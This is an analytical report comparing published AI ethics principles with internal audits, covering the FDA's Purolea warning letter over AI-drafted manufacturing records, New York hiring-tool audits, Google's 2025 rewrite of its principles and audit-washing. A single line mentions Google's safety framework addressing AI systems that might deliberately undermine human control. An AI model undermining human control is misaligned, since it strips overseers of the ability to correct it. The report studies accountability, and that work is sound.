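In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The owner told them the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, according to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April.

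The agency cited Purolea for failing to check that the documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, not for using AI as such. Inspectors also found that the company had sold drugs without first validating its production process, so it had no proof that the process reliably made the intended product. The owner replied that she had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told her.

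An audit that started from the company's own paperwork could easily miss this failure. An auditor who compared the work on the factory floor with the AI-written procedures might have found that staff followed them perfectly, because the comparison would not show which steps the agent had left out. To find the omission, the auditor would have had to check the procedures against each requirement in the regulations. A company that uses a language model to draft its AI Act file or its model cards runs the same risk.

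NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist says it is believed to be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a separate manufacturing deficiency. Both can be right, since a letter can mention AI without citing its misuse as a violation.

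Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent its letter, but the AI documents may have had little to do with that. FDA also cited insects and filth in the factory, batches that nobody had tested for harmful microbes, and products for shingles and genital herpes that it had never approved. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent produces for its manufacturing controls. FDA also recommended that the company hire a consultant to audit the whole operation. The case shows that a regulator can enforce a duty to review AI-written records, though an inspector had to visit the site to discover that nobody had reviewed Purolea's.

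### Have findings changed any systems?

The clearest change in New York came from an employer that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in the city, to comply with the law. The company kept using them elsewhere, and because it had avoided an audit, nobody learned whether they were biased.

Another employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took the report down. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, or it may only have removed the evidence. It did not answer when the researchers asked.

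Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described smaller effects. One said that some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once the first results pointed to a problem. Another said that audits had led clients to gather their scattered information about an AI system into a single document. Both benefits are plausible, but the people reporting them sell audits, and neither benefit by itself makes a tool fairer.

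Anthropic, a frontier developer, planned corrections to a risk report after METR criticised it, which improved the document but did not change the model. In none of these examples did a company delay or cancel a launch because of an internal auditor's finding, though companies have little reason to announce such a decision.

Repeated audits could in principle show whether tools improve. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but the reports often gave no version number. Some second audits used newer data, while others appeared to use data from the same period as the first. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have fixed the tool, different people might have applied, or the auditor might have chosen different records. An internal auditor can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions on the same applications.

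### Where audits get stuck

An auditor first has to know that a system exists. In 2025, the state comptroller audited four New York State agencies, which used AI for purposes such as monitoring inmates and detecting licence fraud. He concluded that "there's no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards", as quoted in BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. New York City compiles a list each year, and the March 2026 edition included a record number of tools. But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary, according to City & State (2026), which covered a later audit by the comptroller. If an agency forgets a tool or does not think of it as AI, the tool will be missing from the list auditors would choose from.

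A company's internal auditors could compare its list of AI systems with other records. Invoices would reveal software that a department bought without telling anyone, and login records would show who uses it. This comparison takes a few days and is often a better first step than a detailed audit of a single model that everyone already knows about.

Deciding which systems an audit should cover can take as long as testing them. AstraZeneca had to make that decision for itself. New York's law leaves it largely to employers, who can avoid paying for an audit by concluding that their tool only assists a recruiter. Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools the law covers. By having someone other than the tool's owner decide, and by keeping a written reason for each exclusion, an internal audit department can reduce the temptation to exclude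 tools that should be audited. An auditor can then check the reason against how recruiters actually use the tool.

Vendors are another obstacle for auditors. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most employers get their tools from vendors, which hold the data and know how the model works. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from data they needed. Published model cards seldom provide the missing information, since many include little about limitations. An employer has the most influence before it signs the purchase contract, which should give its auditors the right to see test data and version histories and to be notified of changes.

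Finally, the law may not require anyone to act on an audit's result. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies with that law without fixing or abandoning the tool. The audit could still help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case under other laws. This puts some pressure on employers, but Wright and colleagues point out that it also discourages them from publishing. The city's maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client to keep a bad audit private and risk the fine.

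### What confidential audits hide

Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In their experience, many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Published ratios look much better, as one would expect if employers mainly publish good results.

Selective publication could make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 40 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If a quarter of those 40 employers publish their audits, and three quarters of the other 60 do, the public sees 10 audits with a low ratio and 45 without one. About 18 percent of published audits would then contain a low ratio, compared with 40 percent of all audits.

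The public record could make hiring tools look fairer than they are, but it could also make internal auditors look less effective than they are. When an auditor finds a fault before launch and the company repairs it, there is usually no public record of it, while a fault the auditor missed may be reported in a newspaper or a warning letter.

Secrecy also makes it harder for auditors to learn from one another. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), an account of an audit at the Dutch agency DUO, argued that undisclosed reports hold back public knowledge of auditing standards. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work, and warned that outsiders could hardly verify claims that a product had been audited. Companies could publish more without exposing trade secrets or personal data,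 such as a half-page yearly count of systems audited, serious findings, repairs that passed a second test, and launches that managers delayed.

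## Ethical principles and audits compared as a basis for accountability

Companies say they publish AI principles and audit AI systems for the same reason, to be accountable for what the systems do. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), those to whom a company answers, such as a board, a regulator or the public, must be able to see what the company did, and there must be a sanction if it did wrong. Principles and audits each provide part of what is needed.

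### The case for principles

People can agree on principles before they know enough to write rules. In 2023, 15 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments were narrow, covering only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, but no equivalent rules existed.

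Principles also cover cases that rule-makers did not address. US bank regulators left AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance, so an auditor using only that text had no criterion for assessing an agent that handles loan applications. A bank that had promised to let customers discuss any refusal with a person could apply that promise as soon as it began using the agent.

A principle can give people grounds to object to a system that passes its tests. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs rather than their medical need. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black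 patients made up 17.7 percent of those selected, but would have made up 46.5 percent if the selection had followed need. The model predicted costs well, so a test of its accuracy would have found little wrong. Anyone who believed that care should go to the sickest had a reason to question the use of predicted costs, although researchers still needed the data to prove the harm.

In a 2022 defence of principlism, the view that a few general principles can guide a profession, Seger also argues that culture matters because no rule covers every decision and people follow rules more willingly when they share the values behind them. A doctor who believes in patients' autonomy makes sure that they understand an operation, while one who thinks "doctor knows best" may only collect a signature on the consent form. Similarly, an employer can require recruiters to reread 50 rejected CVs a week, but it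 is much harder to require them to read with an open mind.

### The case for audits

An audit can find that a system has failed because it checks the system against a specific rule. If the rule allows a gap of three percentage points in pass rates, a gap of twelve violates it, while no test result can contradict a statement like "we are committed to fairness". The auditor also has to identify who was responsible for the rule, keep the evidence and return later to check whether anyone fixed the problem. This process doesn't depend on the developers caring about fairness, since they have to produce the test results either way.

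Audits can also protect employees who put the public interest before their employer's. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that these people often suffer serious personal consequences. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is safer citing a failed test than raising only a personal objection.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Mittelstadt's main argument is that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development does not meet. By 2019, many statements of AI ethics had settled on principles resembling the four classic ones of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice), and this resemblance made the AI principles look promising. Some of the conditions Mittelstadt identified have changed a good deal since then.

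Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies, by contrast, owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people their systems judge are often not their customers. For example, employers buy the CV-screening tools that reject applicants. This is still largely true in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but members of the public cannot sue them for neglecting that purpose. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to protect applicants from certain harms, which is much less than a duty to act in an applicant's best interests.

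Medicine also has a long professional history and has revised its norms after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed experiments on people in Nazi Germany, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software developers come from many fields, and in most countries they still need no licence to build a hiring tool. Mittelstadt describes their codes of ethics as short and theoretical. Since 2019, professional bodies have written much more detailed norms, but mainly for auditors and managers.

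The third condition is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. Mittelstadt's description of these methods is out of date, because SMACTR, *capAI* and the EU's quality management standard all appeared later. However, it is still doubtful that the newer methods are proven. AstraZeneca could not establish whether its ethics-based audit had prevented harm, and Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming. Better tools also cannot remove the whole difficulty, because part of it is logical. Even if everyone agreed that hiring should be fair, that would not justify choosing the four-fifths rule over equal opportunity, or the reverse. Mittelstadt concludes that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

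Legal and professional accountability has changed the most. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can revoke the doctor's licence. In 2019, AI developers faced little comparable accountability outside areas such as data protection. The European Commission now enforces duties on providers of general-purpose models, and California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks. But the EU's requirements for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. The new laws also mostly punish companies, and managers who approve bad systems have no professional licence that a board could revoke.

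Mittelstadt wants companies to keep principles, but also recommends binding accountability structures, documentation of models and datasets, independent ethical auditing, and licences for developers of high-risk systems. Seger accepts that companies can use principles as cover and that regulation is necessary. They disagree about how much principles contribute. Mittelstadt treats a shared culture as something principles need in order to work, while Seger thinks principles help to create it. She gives the example of patient autonomy, which became a norm among doctors only after ethicists had stated it as a principle. If she is right, the lack of a professional culture in AI is a reason to promote principles.

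### Does a code change what developers decide?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a related question in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM is a large association of computing professionals. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had joined a company as lead developer, and gave them 11 short cases. Most of the cases came from dilemmas that developers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. For each case, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

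The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. They told 90 of them only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version, with a link to the full text.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an inspection. In that case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

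The study could have missed a modest effect, however. With groups of 49 and 56, it had a good chance of detecting a difference in a single case only if that difference was roughly 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for many comparisons raises that threshold. It would usually have missed the effect of a code that changed one in ten developers' decisions. The largest difference was in a case about intellectual property, where 71 percent of professionals with the code and 50 percent of those without it chose the same action. This is weak evidence that the code worked, because with 22 comparisons, chance alone would produce a result at least that striking about four times in ten.

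The design also made an effect harder to find, because both groups had just heard that the company took ethics seriously. The experiment recorded only what people said they would do. The researchers tracked whether students opened the code but not whether professionals did. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that handing developers a code changes their decisions dramatically, but it provides little evidence about Seger's claim, which concerns years of training and pressure from colleagues.

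McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect. A review of such evidence, cited by Mittelstadt, suggests that the results differ because a code has a discernible effect only when an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it.

In an unplanned finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more cautious. Still, a company that trains developers could cheaply try teaching its principles through real failures.

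### Google rewrites its principles

Google published its first AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven for the US Department of Defense. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew that contract and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles, which had listed uses it would "not pursue". In the new version, according to Quartz, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

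Google explained its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published with the change. It said that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones, that other organisations had since published common standards, and that democracies should lead AI development. Google also wanted companies and governments with shared values to cooperate on AI that supports national security. It still promised to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. Someone who thinks democracies need AI for their defence could reasonably see the revision as an improvement. The problem for accountability is that Google needed no outside agreement to make the revision and faced no penalty for breaking with its old promise.

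On 3 February, a proposal for software that selects targets for missiles would have failed an internal audit against the company's own principles. Two days later, the auditor would have had to ask whether the oversight was "appropriate" and the due diligence sufficient, and the proposal might have passed. Raji and colleagues recommend that companies use their own principles as the standard for their audits, but that standard changes whenever a company revises its principles.

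Meanwhile, Google's procedures were becoming more detailed. On the same day, it updated its Frontier Safety Framework, adding recommendations on protecting models from theft and an approach to systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes how the company manages risks in line with the NIST framework. An auditor who checked only procedures could have reported progress in the same week that Google removed the bans.

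Publication did have some value, because critics could compare the two texts. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". If the bans had existed only in an internal audit manual, outsiders would probably never have learned of their removal.

### Auditing as ritual

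Long before anyone audited AI, critics argued that audits could produce empty accountability. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes how auditing in Britain and North America expanded rapidly from the early 1980s, beyond finance into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Auditors cannot watch all the work of a hospital or a school, so they examine the organisation's system for checking itself, and the organisation produces the records they need. Outsiders feel reassured, although nobody may have looked closely at the treatment or the teaching.

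The weekly rereading of rejected CVs could easily become such a ritual if auditors only counted the log entries, because everyone could then follow the rules without helping any applicant.

Writing in The Independent in 1994, as his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* appeared, Power accepted that audits are necessary, "often very demanding ones", because organisations tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace more public, local and face-to-face accountability. Critics have challenged his theory, and Power (2024) responds in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a new account of how making audit trails shapes organisations.

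In the pollution trial in Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. This suggests that organisers can fix a ritual audit, at least where an auditor can measure the harm.

Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, warns that automation could turn auditing into one more app attached to the audited organisation's systems, with evidence that is no longer independent and human auditors who have lost their skills. Tools that collect evidence during training already run inside the developer's systems, so an auditor should get some evidence from elsewhere.

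### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's 2022 paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that let a company claim credit for work it hasn't done. "Ethics washing" is the same accusation made about published principles. One example of audit-washing involves the outside privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies to obtain when it settles cases against them. An assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against the company several times, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so the paper describes them as less rigorous than audits against a standard set by someone else.

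An outside standard does not always help, though. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studies audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. It explores how a badly designed standard can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but do not achieve its creators' goals. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, since employers have published audits based on invented test data.

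Meta's civil rights audit had a different fault, which was that nobody could compel the company to act on it. Facebook, as the company was then called, commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors were independent, and their final report, published in July 2020, was 89 pages long and severe. It called some of the company's decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, answered that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. One of the auditors later wrote that the work had produced important tangible results.

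The German Marshall Fund proposes that every audit regime specify who audits, what they examine, why and how. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", that outside auditing needs credible standards, and that industry-led standards lack credibility. The charge of safety-washing fits companies that advertise an internal audit without publishing it. A company that keeps its audit secret cannot use it to impress the public, but it can still mislead its own directors, and a standards board would not learn of this unless someone gave it access to the audit.

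### When the harm lies in the purpose

An honest audit against a good standard can still overlook important problems. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects that audits focus on procedure and performance and seldom address the business model. It repeats two other critics' question of whether a system that did its job perfectly would be just. It also cites Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms and said she would never audit Facebook, because the harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

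Ragnedda and Ruiu call one form of this problem "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors confirm that the system meets the target. The audit then gives the original choice authority in the eyes of the public, even if nobody meant to hide anything. In the health case, an audit could have certified that the system predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

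Their remedy is a "power test", which adds four questions to an audit:

- Who defined the problem, and which alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can challenge a decision and get it corrected?

Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not make policy, but argue that a system's objective is already a policy choice and that treating it as a technical detail only shields it from scrutiny. This argument is persuasive up to a point. An auditor can establish that a hospital chose cost as the objective because the data were easy to get, and that nobody considered illness, without deciding how the hospital should ration care. SMACTR's scoping stage already partly does this. However, an auditor's questions do not give patients any power over what the hospital decides.

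*Making Algorithms Public* (2024) would change the aim of auditing more radically. It argues that auditors should help the public to question the institutions that use algorithms, and keep doing so over time, rather than settle the facts about a system and certify it. This approach suits a welfare agency better than a company's internal audit department, which cannot open every unreleased product to public debate. It would also leave a regulator without the clear verdict it may need to impose a fine.

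Critics also argue that both approaches keep stronger laws from being passed. Mittelstadt writes that companies' ethical declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate. The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about audits. It quotes a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce who told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Neither argument proves that legislators would otherwise have acted. The EU adopted the AI Act after years of both principles and audit proposals, so they do not always prevent regulation.

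### Six questions

The table compares the two approaches as companies usually practise them when no law intervenes.

| Question | Published principles | Internal audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company, sometimes following a government or professional body | The company, unless it adopts an outside standard |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular, though employees, journalists and campaigners may | Auditors who did not build the system |
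| What record remains? | The text, and old versions that somebody saved | Criteria, evidence, findings and corrections |
| Who can see it? | Anyone | Managers and the board, and seldom the public |
| What follows failure? | Protest or a damaged reputation, if anyone notices | A correction, if managers agree to one |
| What does it miss? | Breaches inside the company, and conflicts between values | Harm that the criteria leave out, including a bad purpose |

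Audits have the clearest advantage over principles in checking systems and keeping records. If a retrained CV-screening tool starts rejecting people with foreign diplomas, an auditor with the change records and test results has a fair chance of finding out, while principles alone would not reveal the problem. Principles are more visible to the people affected. An applicant can read a company's promise of fair hiring and quote it in a complaint, but will probably never see the audit that found the fault.

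Ethical principles and audits differ less than one might expect in who sets the standard. A company that can delete a principle can also raise an audit's permitted gap in pass rates from three points to ten, and the second change is easier to make quietly. Neither approach guarantees consequences when the standard isn't met. *Outsider Oversight*, which compares audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms, and that the design of the institutions around those audits needs sustained attention.

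### Principles as criteria, law as consequence

An audit can use ethical principles as its criteria and rely on the law to impose consequences for failure. Research on human subjects in the United States has worked roughly this way since the 1970s. After the Tuskegee study became public, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions to have research proposals reviewed and created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. The report's principles gave review boards criteria for judging proposals, and institutions that ignored the rules could lose federal money. Mittelstadt and Seger can both cite this history as support, because the law and the principles developed together.

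California's SB 53 applies a similar idea to frontier AI developers' own safety frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company covered by the law therefore cannot drop a commitment silently, though the law would not stop a change like Google's, for which the company gave reasons. The company still sets its own standard, so the arrangement works well only if the original commitments were demanding.

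The EU went further and wrote principles into law. According to Verma and colleagues, the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group laid the groundwork for the AI Act. Human oversight, for example, went from a recommendation to a legal requirement for high-risk systems. A vendor cannot withdraw that requirement as it could one of its own principles, but it can still choose many of the limits and metrics, and its principles will influence those choices.

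The Act also requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it affects, what the risks are and how people can seek redress. The Act encourages them to involve those groups only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would make this compulsory for important public uses, and would also require an account of what would happen without AI. Both changes would add the system's purpose to a file that an authority can inspect.

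For the CV-screening tool, a company could start from the principle that it judges applicants on their ability to do the job. Employment law would set a minimum that the company cannot revise. The auditor would check the pass rates and also notice that the tool predicts which applicants past managers hired, which is not the same as ability. If the tool failed the audit, the result would go to the board, and the company would have to withdraw the tool until it passed a second test. If the tool also broke the law, a court or regulator could impose a penalty whether or not the board was willing to act.

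The company should also treat its principles as a controlled document, with a version number, a date, written reasons for each change and the board's approval. When someone proposes a revision, the auditor could list the products that fail under the old text but would pass under the new one, so that directors would know if they were changing a principle just to excuse a product.

Even so, some objections will match none of the criteria. A recruiter may notice that the tool marks down people who left work to care for a parent, even though it does well on every test of pass rates by sex and ethnicity. An audit department needs a way to receive such objections, compare them with the company's principles and decide whether to add a criterion. Otherwise the recruiter is likely to be told only that the tool passed its audit.
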